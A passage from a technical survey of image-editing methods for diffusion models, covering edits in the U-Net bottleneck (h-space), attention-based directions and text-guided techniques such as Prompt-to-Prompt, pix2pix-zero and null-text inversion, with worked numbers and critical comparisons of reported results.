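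Training takes about 20 minutes on three consumer graphics cards. The edit applies only to the early steps, which determine the large features of a picture. Adding a smile takes edits from step 1,000 down to step 513. Turning a photograph into a self-portrait by Frida Kahlo is a bigger change, so that edit continues to step 321. Ordinary denoising follows, and the last steps add a little fresh noise to improve fine detail.

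### Is the second pass necessary?

Haas and colleagues used the shifted activations in both P_t and D_t, which needs only one pass of the network per step. The edits were weaker, but after the researchers adjusted the scale, the images looked very similar to Asyrp's. Asyrp therefore seems to amplify an edit that plain addition can also make.

This is compatible with the algebra. The cancellation is nearly complete within one small step, but an edit covers hundreds of steps, and small changes in a consistent direction add up. Each changed x_t also affects what the network computes next. Kwon and colleagues demonstrated the cancellation with random noise, which probably doesn't build up the way changes that add a smile do.

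The total also depends on the sampler. Haas and colleagues mostly used one that adds fresh noise at each step, which makes D_t smaller, so it cancels less of the change in P_t. For the small step in the table, the total would be −0.014 Δε, about twice as large as with DDIM.

### One shift for many images and steps

The shift from Asyrp's small network depends on the image, so it is a local direction. Kwon and colleagues tested whether a fixed vector would do as well:

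- Across images. A shift that they optimized for one face also made other faces smile. Averaging the shifts from 20 images gave almost the same edits as computing a new one for each image.
- Across time steps. Replacing the separate shifts for each step with a single average vector again gave similar pictures, though details such as hair sometimes changed slightly.
- Across strengths. Doubling or halving a shift changed the attribute accordingly, and a negative multiple reversed it, although training had used only positive ones. Adding the shifts for several attributes changed all of them.

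For comparison, they tried shifting the predicted noise directly while still leaving D_t alone. A shift optimized for one face then distorted the others.

These tests cover the properties that make a global direction useful, but the evidence is example pictures, with no measurement of how linear the change is. The results were less regular for edits that take a face outside the training data, such as turning it into a Neanderthal. In those edits, the shift at each step moved further from the average vector as denoising progressed.

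Kwon and colleagues also ran a user study with 80 participants, comparing Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole diffusion model for each edit. People preferred Asyrp overall in 95% of comparisons for smiling and sad faces, 77% for churches, and 63% for faces in the style of Pixar or Neanderthals. The 95% figure is the least reliable because no official DiffusionCLIP models existed for those two expressions, so Kwon and colleagues trained their own.

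### Principal components at each step

Haas and colleagues applied the idea of GANSpace to h-space. They generated many faces, saved the bottleneck activations at every denoising step, and ran PCA separately for each step. Direction j consists of the j-th component from each step, and an edit adds each component at the step it came from. This works only if the j-th component has roughly the same meaning at every step. PCA doesn't guarantee that, because components can change order or sign between steps.

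In a model trained on CelebA-HQ faces, the components included pose, gender, age and smiling. As in GANs, the leading components mostly made large changes. Smiling was the only one the researchers found that changed just one part of the face, and none closed the eyes.

The first two components changed pose and gender, while random directions of the same length made only minor changes. Longer steps in random directions damaged the picture without producing a recognisable edit.

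This control is fairer than the one in *GANSpace*, where the components also carried far more variance than the random directions. But even when the steps are equal in length, a long random step soon leads to activations that never occur in normal use, because activations vary a lot along the leading components and very little along most other directions. The damage is therefore unsurprising, and the better evidence for PCA is that its components have recognisable effects.

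PCA performed much worse in Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*. In their pictures, it changed expression, rotation and age but caused severe distortion or entanglement. One possible reason is that they summed each bottleneck channel over its grid, which discards the position of each feature, while Haas and colleagues kept the full grid. The two groups also used different face models. The disagreement remains unresolved because both groups relied on selected pictures, and Park and colleagues presented PCA as inferior to their own method.

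### Singular vectors of the Jacobian

PCA finds directions in which many images differ. To find directions for a single image, one can look for the small change that would affect it most. SeFa does this for a linear layer with the matrix A. For a non-linear network, the Jacobian, which is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, replaces A. Its leading right singular vectors are the input directions that change the output most.

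Both groups use this idea, but with different inputs and outputs:

| | Haas and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Output | predicted noise | bottleneck activations h_t |
| Input | bottleneck activations h_t | noisy image x_t |
| Where the edit is added | h_t | x_t |

Haas and colleagues' version keeps x_t fixed. The predicted clean image is x_t minus a multiple of the predicted noise, with the result rescaled, so the directions that change the predicted noise most also change the predicted clean image most.

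Their Jacobian has 196,608 rows and 32,768 columns, or about 6.4 billion entries. They avoid computing it by using power iteration, which multiplies a vector by JᵀJ again and again until it settles on the leading singular vector. The small matrix from the PCA example shows how quickly this can work. Starting from (1, 0), the first three multiplications give

$$(5, 2), \quad (29, 14), \quad (173, 86)$$

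The ratio of the second number to the first is 0.40, then 0.48, then 0.497, approaching the correct value of 0.5. Automatic differentiation can do each multiplication without storing the matrix.

The resulting directions opened and closed the mouth or eyes and raised the eyebrows, which PCA had not done. An editor can also mark a region of the picture and look only for directions that change the predicted noise there. Each direction came from one face but produced similar changes in others. The researchers again show this in pictures and don't report how often a transferred direction fails.

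### Labelled examples and projection

Neither PCA nor the Jacobian gives its directions names. For named attributes, Haas and colleagues labelled generated faces with a classifier and took the examples with the highest and lowest scores. If q⁺ and q⁻ are their activations in h-space, the direction is the average difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(q_i^+ - q_i^-\right)$$

This method is closer to the averaged codes of Radford and colleagues than to InterFaceGAN's SVM. Haas and colleagues also extracted directions for happiness, sadness and surprise from real photographs of 100 people, after inverting the photographs with DDIM. Boundary Diffusion is closer to InterFaceGAN. According to Schaerf and colleagues, it moves diffusion latents perpendicular to a boundary between attributes.

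The averaged directions were strongly entangled, so Haas and colleagues removed the unwanted attributes with InterFaceGAN's projection. They edited 100 faces, repeated the test ten times and used CLIP to score five attributes. The table gives the change in the intended attribute and the largest change in any of the other four.

| Edit | Intended, original | Largest side effect, original | Intended, projected | Largest side effect, projected |
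|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

Before projection, three of the five edits changed another attribute more than the intended one. After projection, every edit changed its intended attribute the most. The margin was smallest for the glasses edit (0.38 against 0.36), because projection raised its effect on the hat score from 0.14 to 0.36. The age edit still raised the glasses score by 0.38, compared with 0.40 before. InterFaceGAN's age edit in W also added glasses, even though the age and glasses normals were at right angles, so linear projection seems to have a similar weakness in GANs and diffusion models. Some of these effects may come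 from CLIP, if it confuses one accessory with another.

### A trained shift block

*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts Voynov and Babenko's idea of training directions to be easy to tell apart. A small network, the shift block, takes h_t and a direction number k and outputs a shift, which is scaled by a random strength s during training. A reconstructor learns to recover k and s, as in the GAN version.

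This was harder than in a GAN, partly because the shift block could make its edits easy to recognise by ruining the pictures. In a test on handwritten digits, a penalty on pixel changes did not prevent this, and all the digits turned into fixed, meaningless patterns. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a discriminator, trained to distinguish edited images from unedited ones, and trained the shift block to produce images that the discriminator would classify as unedited. They also initialised the block so that it changed nothing at first.

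The other difficulty was memory, because training has to send gradients back through every denoising step. To save memory, the method runs the whole process once and stores only the noisy images between steps. It then recomputes the steps one at a time, in reverse order, to obtain the gradients, which makes training slower.

Zhang and colleagues call their directions global because direction k is meant to have the same effect on every image. The shift still depends on h_t, however, so it isn't a fixed vector.

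### A curved latent space

Park and colleagues explain the trouble with x_T in geometric terms. They measure a small step v in the noisy image by how far it moves the bottleneck activations:

$$\|v\|_{\text{pb}}^2 = v^T J^T J\, v, \qquad J = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

This is called a pullback metric because it carries the ordinary measure of length in h-space back to x_t. J depends on the image, so the same step can have different lengths in different places. A space with such a measure is Riemannian. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the shortest path between two points in such a space is generally a curve, called a geodesic.

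For example, suppose x_t has two coordinates. At one image, J might multiply the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.5, and at another image it might do the opposite. The best editing direction is then (1, 0) for the first image and (0, 1) for the second. A straight path from the first image to the second keeps the same direction throughout, but moving in that direction may change the internal features a lot at the start and very little at the end.

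Measuring changes in the finished picture, a more obvious choice, would require the Jacobian of the whole chain of perhaps 100 denoising steps, as *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out. Park and colleagues need only the first half of the U-Net at one step, but they have to assume that straight-line distance is meaningful in h-space. They base this assumption on Kwon and colleagues' evidence of linearity.

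For a long edit, they take many short steps and correct the direction after each:

1. Find a direction v at the current x_t and the matching direction u in h-space.
2. Move x_t a short distance along v.
3. Compute the leading directions at the new point, and project u onto the space they span.
4. Convert the result back into a direction in x_t, and repeat from step 2.

One test of whether the space is curved compared paths between 50 pairs of face images. It divided each path into 30 segments and added up how much the leading directions turned from one segment to the next. If the same directions worked everywhere, the total would be zero.

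| Path | Total turning |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 10.29 |
| Arc of a great circle | 7.69 |
| Short steps with corrected directions | 5.98 |

The straight line did worst, which supports the account, but part of its disadvantage comes simply from passing through unusually weak noise. Two independent noise images are almost at right angles, so the point halfway between them has only 71% of the usual length. The network never receives such weak noise at that step in training. The arc keeps the usual length and still turns 29% more than the corrected path. However, the correction is designed to follow the leading directions, so the corrected path's low score is partly a result of that design.

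A direction in x_t is therefore reliable only near the image for which it was computed. In a long straight edit, the vector gradually stops matching the intended change. Even with corrected directions, Park and colleagues had to restore the contrast of the predicted image after each edit, because strong edits otherwise became oversaturated.

Global directions are still possible to some extent. At the first denoising step, the leading directions of different faces overlapped much more than random ones would, so Park and colleagues averaged the closest matches in h-space. The averaged directions rotated or aged many images in the same way. At later steps, more directions had effects of similar size, which made matching harder. Edits at the first step changed hair colour and length, while edits halfway through changed makeup and wrinkles.

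Some of these directions, like those in GANs, mixed attributes that occur together in the training photographs. For instance, the direction for long hair turned a man into a woman.

### Beyond aligned faces

Most of these results come from portraits in which the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place. When Haas and colleagues tried their PCA and Jacobian methods on models that generate churches and bedrooms, the resulting changes were harder to interpret.

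Alignment is a likely reason, because the bottleneck activations form an 8 × 8 grid and a fixed shift adds a smile at the same grid positions every time. This works for a centred face but would miss a mouth elsewhere in the picture. A code in StyleGAN's W has no grid positions, which may help explain why PCA also gave useful controls there for cats and cars.

On ImageNet, Kwon and colleagues found that a single orange, a pile of oranges and a sliced orange had different latents, so they had to train each edit on a collection of similar images. In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), Park, Kwon and colleagues found that the leading directions stayed similar across denoising steps for models of aligned faces and flowers but not for ImageNet.

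That second paper also simplified the editing method, so that it changes x_t only once, at a single step. Instead of adding v itself, it adds the difference that v makes to the predicted noise:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t + v) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big]$$

Here γ is the edit strength. The formula resembles guidance but uses a small step v in place of the prompt. It gave cleaner pictures than adding v directly.

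In their first paper, Park and colleagues found fewer usable directions in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and some of them produced abrupt changes. Averaged directions worked only within one prompt, such as "Cyberpunk city". The second paper used this dependence on the prompt by computing the directions with a prompt. For the prompt "Lion", all the leading directions made the picture more lion-like.

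Kwon and colleagues also found that Asyrp seldom changes a picture's overall style. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) nevertheless uses h-space in a latent diffusion model to guide artistic style. It reports that activations for different artists formed separate clusters at all four noise levels tested. This is evidence that the bottleneck contains information about style, but separate clusters don't by themselves show that moving between them gives a good edit.

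### Directions from attention weights

*Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing* (Anand, Vali and colleagues, 2025) returned to SeFa's approach of deriving directions from the weights. A self-attention layer lets each position in a feature map use information from the others. It multiplies the features at each position by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to obtain a query, a key and a value. The match between queries and keys determines how much of each value goes to each position.

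Anand and colleagues look for the shift in the features that changes the layer's output most. With some simplifying assumptions, this leads to the eigenvectors of

$$C = W_Q^T W_Q + W_K^T W_K + W_V^T W_V$$

The method adds an eigenvector to the features at noise steps between 80% and 50% of the maximum. It needs no sample images or training.

The derivation mainly assumes that the features at these noisy steps are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It also assumes that each position attends mainly to itself, which doesn't follow from the first assumption. Between two lines, it switches from W_V W_Vᵀ to W_VᵀW_V, and these matrices generally have different eigenvectors. The edits therefore have to be judged by their results rather than by the derivation.

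The researchers tested 15 directions on 100 CelebA-HQ faces:

| | Asyrp | Park and colleagues' second method | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity to the original | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Identity similarity | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Directional CLIP score | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Editing time | 475 seconds | 80 seconds | 3 seconds |

Higher values are better in the first three rows. Speed is the clearest advantage, at 3 seconds compared with 79 for the fastest rival. This is a saving of 96%, although the paper's abstract gives it as 60%.

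The quality scores are less conclusive. A weaker edit leaves the picture and the person's identity more intact, and the directional CLIP score depends only on the direction of the change, so a weak edit can score well on all three measures. Without matched edit strengths, it is hard to say how much of the lead comes from better directions. The paper also shows edits of cats, cars and rooms, which changed mainly pose and shape, but gives scores only for faces.

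### Carrying StyleGAN's controls into h-space

*GeoNaviDiff*, from October 2026, takes its controls from StyleGAN2's style channels and uses a diffusion model to produce the edited photograph. It also disputes the assumption that straight steps are appropriate in h-space. Adding a shift Δh changes the squared length of the activations to

$$\|h + \lambda\,\Delta h\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\lambda\,\langle h, \Delta h\rangle + \lambda^2\|\Delta h\|^2$$

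Even a shift at right angles to h makes the activations longer, because of the last term. The paper cites Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, for the finding that the length of the bottleneck activations correlates with that of the skip connections, and that disrupting this correlation causes visible artefacts. GeoNaviDiff therefore keeps the length fixed and moves the activations along a great circle on a sphere, as Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues did with BigGAN's codes.

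A network called the Navigator predicts the direction and size of the edit. Its training examples come from StyleGAN2:

1. Invert a photograph with e4e and generate its reconstruction. Then change one style channel and generate the edited version.
2. Add the same noise to the photograph and to both generated images, and record the bottleneck activations for each.
3. Measure the movement along the sphere from the reconstruction to the edited version.
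4. Transfer this movement to the activations of the photograph, and train the Navigator to predict it from the style change, the denoising step and the photograph's activations.

Comparing the photograph directly with the edited version would measure the inversion error as well as the edit. Suppose the photograph is at 0 on some scale, its reconstruction at 0.3 and the edited version at 0.5. The edit changed the image by 0.2, but the direct comparison would give 0.5.

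During editing, GeoNaviDiff also denoises an unedited copy of the photograph and computes every shift from that copy, so that an error at one step doesn't affect the Navigator's input at the next. One Navigator handles many style channels, whereas Asyrp trains a new network for each attribute.

The paper compares the methods using FID and a measure of how far changes spread outside the intended region. Lower is better for both.

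| Images | FID, Asyrp | FID, GeoNaviDiff | Spread, Asyrp | Spread, GeoNaviDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces (FFHQ) | 53.91 | 26.78 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Animal faces | 20.90 | 13.66 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Cars | 28.52 | 18.92 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

These improvements are large and extend to cars, which most earlier work on h-space had not measured. As with the attention method, weaker edits would improve both scores. GeoNaviDiff also has the highest DCI disentanglement score of the methods tested (0.76 on human faces), but it takes its coordinates from StyleSpace, which already scores well on DCI, so the result is only partly due to the diffusion model. In example pictures with matched edit strengths, moving along the sphere preserved identity better than adding a straight shift, and computing the shifts from the unedited copy mattered most for strong edits.

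GeoNaviDiff needs a StyleGAN2 generator and an inversion encoder for the same kind of image, so it can't supply a control that StyleGAN2 lacks. Like the other methods that edit h-space, it depends on the U-Net's bottleneck, which diffusion transformers don't have. Anand and colleagues' method needs only attention layers, but they tested it on U-Nets and left transformers to future work.

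## Text-guided zero-shot editing with diffusion models

The prompt of a text-to-image diffusion model is a more obvious control than h-space, because a user can rewrite it. The main difficulty is that even a small change to the prompt tends to change the whole image.

### DiffusionCLIP: a new model for each prompt

An early text-driven method, by Kim, Kwon and Ye (2021), in *DiffusionCLIP*, used diffusion models that take no text at all. CLIP supplied the link to the prompt, as in StyleGAN-NADA:

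1. Invert 50 photographs with DDIM, stopping at an intermediate noise level between steps 300 and 600 out of 1,000.
2. Denoise them again in only six steps, and compare the results with the originals using the directional CLIP loss. The text change might be from "face" to "angry face".
3. Add a penalty for changes in the pixels and, where it matters, in the person's identity.
4. Adjust the weights of the diffusion model to reduce the total.

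DiffusionCLIP retrains the diffusion model for every new prompt, which takes one to seven minutes. The retrained model can then make the same edit in any photograph of the same kind. Kim and colleagues call their method zero-shot because it needs no pictures of the target, but a zero-shot edit also requires no training for that particular edit, and DiffusionCLIP doesn't meet this condition. The editor also has to store a separate copy of the network for each prompt.

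DiffusionCLIP's clearest advantage was in reconstructing photographs. On faces, its LPIPS was 0.07 to 0.09, compared with 0.22 for e4e and 0.13 for optimizing a GAN's latent code. Its edits to makeup, tan and hair colour also preserved identity better, with a similarity of 0.70 compared with 0.35 for StyleCLIP.

Results from a user study with 6,000 votes were more mixed. For edits such as adding a beard to an ordinary portrait, 50.1% chose DiffusionCLIP over StyleCLIP's global direction. That share rose to 69.7% for portraits with unusual views, hands or fine details, which GANs reconstruct badly. It reached 88.9% or more for zombie or sketch prompts, but StyleCLIP's fixed generator could hardly produce those images.

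### The difference between two predictions

A text-conditioned model needs no CLIP loss and no fine-tuning, because two prompts already define an edit. If the editor replaces a prompt c with c', the prediction without a prompt cancels out of the guidance formula, and the guided prediction changes by

$$\hat{\epsilon}(c') - \hat{\epsilon}(c) = s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c') - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\big]$$

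Take a single pixel near the corner of a mouth, with a guidance strength s of 7.5, the default in Stable Diffusion:

| Prompt | Prediction | Prediction after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | |
| "a face" | 0.20 | 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.85 |
| "a smiling face" | 0.26 | 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.16 = 1.30 |

The values for the two prompts differ by only 0.06, but guidance increases the difference to 0.45. The same calculation applies to every value in the image. In Stable Diffusion, these are the 16,384 values of the compressed image (64 × 64 × 4), not pixels.

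The model recomputes the difference between two predictions at each denoising step, and the result depends on the noisy image, the step and the position in the picture. An editing direction such as InterFaceGAN's is fixed. The difference can therefore put a smile wherever the mouth is, which a fixed shift in h-space cannot do, but it may also change other parts of the picture. After the first step, the edited and original images are no longer the same, so later predictions differ because of their input images as well as the prompt.

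### Contrastive prompts

Guidance also amplifies content unrelated to the edit. In the example, ordinary guidance for "a smiling face" adds 7.5 × 0.16 = 1.20 to the prediction without a prompt. Of this, 0.75 comes from "a face" and only 0.45 from the smile.

Wu and De la Torre (2024), in *Contrastive Prompts Improve Disentanglement in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, keep only the second part. They use a positive prompt c⁺ and a baseline prompt c⁻ that differ in a few words, and add the difference to whatever prediction the model would otherwise use:

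$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c^+) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c^-)\big]$$

Wu and De la Torre derive this from a hypothetical classifier that predicts which of the two prompts a noisy image came from. By Bayes' rule, its prediction depends on how much more probable the image is under one prompt than under the other. The prediction changes fastest along the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, which the diffusion model already estimates through its noise predictions. Strictly, λ should depend on the image, but they treat it as a constant to save computation.

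They tested the formula by using Stable Diffusion's text guidance to steer specialised models of cats, dogs and human faces. They then measured the average pixel distance between images with and without the guidance:

| | Cats | Dogs | Human faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 0.341 | 0.287 | 0.118 |
| Contrastive prompts | 0.271 | 0.265 | 0.104 |

The distance fell by 8% to 21%. A weaker edit would also reduce it, so the drop alone doesn't show that the edits were cleaner. The example pictures are more persuasive. With contrastive prompts, the changed pixels clearly outline the requested tongue or tennis ball, while ordinary guidance spreads the changes more widely.

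### Switching prompts partway through

One way to edit part of a picture and preserve the rest is to keep the original prompt for the first denoising steps, which settle the layout. In *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) started from "a photo of person" and fixed the initial noise. Using "a photo of person with smile" at every step produced a different person. Using the neutral prompt for the first 30% of the steps and the smile prompt for the rest produced the same person smiling.

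They also replaced the sudden switch with a gradual one, mixing the embeddings of the two prompts at each step:

$$c_t = \lambda_t\, c^{(1)} + (1 - \lambda_t)\, c^{(0)}$$

With 50 denoising steps, there are 50 weights λ_t, which an optimizer sets by balancing the directional CLIP loss against a penalty on changes in content. This version is no longer strictly zero-shot, but it trains far fewer parameters than a whole network has. The weights also worked on new images with the same kind of object and edit, although the resulting noise differences cannot be reused.

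In a user study, people preferred the mixed prompts to DiffusionCLIP in almost every respect for six of eight edits. DiffusionCLIP did better at turning faces into sketches and Pixar characters, possibly because its model specialised in faces. Wu, Liu and colleagues had the most trouble with small objects. Adding hats or earrings could change the person's identity, and adding a cake topping could change the style of the cake.

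### Prompt-to-Prompt: carrying over the attention maps

Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, preserve the layout more directly. Their method uses the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network. Each position in the picture supplies a query, and each word of the prompt supplies a key and a value. The attention map is

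$$M = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where d is the length of each key. Entry M_ij is the weight of word j at position i, and the layer's output is MV, a weighted average of the words' values. The maps largely follow the objects, so positions on a bear have high weights for the word "bear".

Prompt-to-Prompt generates the original and edited images side by side from the same noise. At each step, it takes the map M from the original and the values V from the new prompt. If a position has a weight of 0.8 for "lemon" and 0.2 for "cake", it has a weight of 0.8 for "pumpkin" after "pumpkin" replaces "lemon", whatever weight the new prompt would have produced by itself. The lemons in the example picture turn into pumpkins in the same places. Without the copied maps, the prompt "pumpkin cake" produces a completely different cake.

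The method offers three kinds of edit:

- Swapping a word. The original maps replace the new ones, usually only for the early steps.
- Adding a phrase. The words that both prompts share keep their original maps, and the new words get their own.
- Re-weighting a word. The editor multiplies one word's map by a number between −2 and 2, for instance to make a "fluffy red ball" more or less fluffy.

When an edit has to change an object's shape, it is important to copy the first kind of map only in the early steps. In one example, the prompt changed from a bicycle to a car, but copying the maps through all the steps produced another bicycle. Copying them for fewer steps lets the shape change more but preserves less of the original image.

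Hertz and colleagues support these claims with example images. They acknowledge that the maps are too coarse for precise local edits and that the method cannot move objects within an image. The approach has lasted despite these limits, and the survey *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025) describes control of attention maps as one of the most effective techniques for detailed image generation.

### pix2pix-zero: a global direction in text space

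Prompt-to-Prompt requires a description of the original picture and a matching description of the edited one. In pix2pix-zero, the user only names the change, such as "cat" to "dog". Parmar, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation*, turn it into an editing direction in about five seconds:

1. Use the language model GPT-3 to write many sentences about cats and many about dogs.
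2. Compute the text embeddings of all the sentences, average each group, and subtract the cat average from the dog average. The result is Δc.
3. Use a captioning model to describe the photograph, and add Δc to the embedding c of the caption.

This is also a global direction, but in the space of prompts instead of the space of images. Averaging many sentences removes much of what is peculiar to any one example, as averaging codes did for Radford and colleagues.

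The direction alone changes the layout. Parmar and colleagues therefore also compare the edited attention maps with the original ones at every step, and adjust the noisy image to bring them closer:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t - \lambda\, \nabla_{x_t} \big\| M_t^{\text{edit}} - M_t^{\text{ref}} \big\|$$

Prompt-to-Prompt copies the maps exactly, while this procedure lets them differ where the edit needs it.

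The researchers used CLIP to measure how often the edited image was closer to the new description than to the old one. For cats turned into dogs, they also used LPIPS to measure how much the background changed (lower is better).

| Method | Cat to dog | Horse to zebra | Glasses on a cat | Sketch to oil pastel | Background change (cat to dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion and a new word | 72.0% | 94.0% | 37.6% | 32.4% | 0.279 |
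| Prompt-to-Prompt | 66.0% | 18.4% | 69.6% | 10.8% | 0.269 |
| Sentence direction only | 100.0% | 97.6% | 20.8% | 88.4% | 0.274 |
| Sentence direction and map guidance | 92.4% | 75.2% | 71.2% | 75.2% | 0.182 |

The full method preserved the background much better than the others, but this lowered its success rate on horses to 75.2%, compared with 94.0% for simply changing the word. For glasses, however, the map guidance raised the success rate from 20.8% to 71.2%. CLIP both supplies the text embeddings for the direction and scores the result.

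Prompt-to-Prompt was designed to preserve the original image, but it changed the background almost as much as plain word replacement did. One likely reason is that inverting the photographs lost details that copied attention maps can't restore.

Parmar and colleagues also report failures with unusual poses and fine details, such as the position of a zebra's legs and tail. Because the method is slow, they trained a GAN on pairs of images before and after an edit. The GAN made that one edit in 0.018 seconds, about 3,800 times faster. A successor, *Contrastive Learning Guided Latent Diffusion Model for Image-to-Image Translation* (2025), keeps the direction Δc and the guidance from the original attention maps, and steers the edit with a weighted sum of two losses.

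### Changing only the end of the prompt

In *The Curious Case of End Token*, Yesiltepe, Dalva and Yanardag (2024) make an even smaller change to the prompt. CLIP's text encoder processes text from left to right, so the vector for each word depends only on that word and the words before it. The end token comes after every word, so its vector can reflect the whole prompt.

One method adds glasses to a picture of a woman by encoding "a woman" and "a person with eyeglasses" separately. It keeps the word vectors from the first prompt but replaces the end marker's vector with the one from the second prompt, multiplied by an adjustable weight. The word vectors still describe a woman, and the new end-marker vector adds the glasses. Using the same starting noise preserves much of the original picture.

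In a study with 25 participants, the method scored 3.20 out of 5 for edit quality and 3.12 for disentanglement. It beat two of its three competitors, but LEDITS++, another diffusion-based editor, scored 3.58 and 3.27. The individual scores are hard to interpret because the printed questions seem to be swapped. The question listed under edit quality is whether the picture shows the same person, and the one under disentanglement is whether the requested attribute is visible. LEDITS++ scored higher on both, so it ranks above the method even if the labels are swapped.

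### Why guidance breaks DDIM inversion

All these methods can edit a generated image by reusing its starting noise. A real photograph first has to be inverted, and the small errors of DDIM inversion grow when the model uses guidance. Suppose that evaluating the network at a slightly wrong point changes its prediction by δ_c with the prompt and by δ_∅ without it. The error after guidance is

$$\delta = s\,\delta_c - (s-1)\,\delta_\varnothing$$

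With a guidance scale of s = 7.5, errors of 0.02 in the conditional prediction and 0.01 in the unconditional prediction combine to 7.5 × 0.02 − 6.5 × 0.01 = 0.085, more than four times the larger error. Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023) found in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models* that inversion with strong guidance caused visible artefacts. It could also produce non-Gaussian starting noise, which made later edits worse.

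Inverting with s = 1 avoids this amplification but creates a mismatch between inversion and generation. For the pixel in the earlier example, inversion uses the prediction for "a face", which is 0.20. Generation with s = 7.5 uses a prediction of 0.85, so it doesn't reverse the inversion.

Parmar and colleagues tried to make the recovered noise more Gaussian by penalising correlations between neighbouring values. By itself, this penalty raised the success rate for turning cats into dogs only from 72.0% to 72.4%.

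### Null-text optimization

Mokady and colleagues instead adjust the empty prompt. They invert the photograph with s = 1 and store the noisy image z*_t from every step. They then run the process forwards with s = 7.5. At each step, they optimize the embedding of the empty prompt, ∅_t, so that the result lands close to the stored image:

$$\min_{\varnothing_t} \big\| z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar{z}_t, \varnothing_t, c) \big\|^2$$

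Here z̄_t is the image that the previous optimized step produced, and c is the embedding of the real prompt. The network's weights and the real prompt stay the same, so the editor can still use Prompt-to-Prompt afterwards. Pivotal tuning, which inspired the method, had to change the generator.

The example pixel shows what the optimization has to achieve. To reproduce the original step, the guided prediction must be 0.20. If u is the prediction for the adjusted empty prompt, then

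$$u + 7.5\,(0.20 - u) = 0.20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 0.20$$

So the empty prompt should end up giving the same prediction as "a face". With "a smiling face", the guided prediction is then 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.06 = 0.65. The edit still adds 0.45, but now to the value that reconstructs the photograph.

*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) therefore skips Mokady and colleagues' optimization and uses the embedding of the original description in place of the empty prompt, which gives the contrastive formula with the original description as the baseline. The published version, *Negative Prompt Inversion* (2025), reports visually equivalent reconstructions at more than 30 times the speed. The optimization took about two minutes for 500 iterations and almost four for 1,000, although one inversion can serve many edits. The shortcut assumes that the images remain close to the stored ones, so it doesn't correct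 errors from DDIM inversion itself.

*Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts null-text optimization by optimizing an embedding for a style parameter set to zero, rather than the empty prompt's embedding. Optimizing both embeddings together made the results worse.

### Storing the noise at every step

Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli (2023), in *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space*, went back to the sampler that adds fresh noise at each step:

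$$x_{t-1} = \hat{\mu}_t(x_t) + \sigma_t z_t$$

Here μ̂_t is the network's contribution, z_t is the fresh noise and σ_t sets its strength. If an editor stores x_T and every z_t, the process becomes repeatable, and together they can serve as the latent code. The method finds them in two stages:

1. Make a noisy version x_t of the photograph for every step, drawing new, independent noise each time.
2. Going backwards from x_T, solve the equation for the noise that leads from each version to the next:

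$$z_t = \frac{x_{t-1} - \hat{\mu}_t(x_t)}{\sigma_t}$$

The reconstruction is exact by construction and needs no optimization. An edit keeps the stored noise z_t, but the new prompt changes μ̂_t. For example, if x_{t−1} is 0.5, μ̂_t is 0.3 and σ_t is 0.1, then z_t is 2. If the new prompt moves μ̂_t to 0.35, x_{t−1} becomes 0.55.

Exact reconstruction is not enough for editing. When Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues took generated images whose noise they knew, kept that noise and changed the prompt, the structure of the images still changed. Their method works better because its noisy versions of an image are independent and therefore lie further apart than in normal sampling. The noise z_t must bridge larger gaps, so it carries more information about the original image. Shifting all the stored noise sideways by up to 16 pixels also shifted the image with only minor damage, whereas shifting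 ordinary sampling noise destroyed the image's structure.

With these noise maps, pix2pix-zero's LPIPS distance to the original fell from 0.35 to 0.27, while its CLIP accuracy stayed at 0.88. The test covered only 60 image-prompt pairs, but since accuracy did not fall, the edits probably had not just become weaker. The noise maps also made Prompt-to-Prompt's results more similar to the photograph and closer to the text. This supports the suspicion that inversion caused much of Prompt-to-Prompt's poor score on real photographs.

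### Learning from editing instructions

An editing instruction such as "remove the hat" is often easier to write than a full description of the edited picture. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, trained a model to follow such instructions. Since there was no large collection of suitable examples, they generated one:

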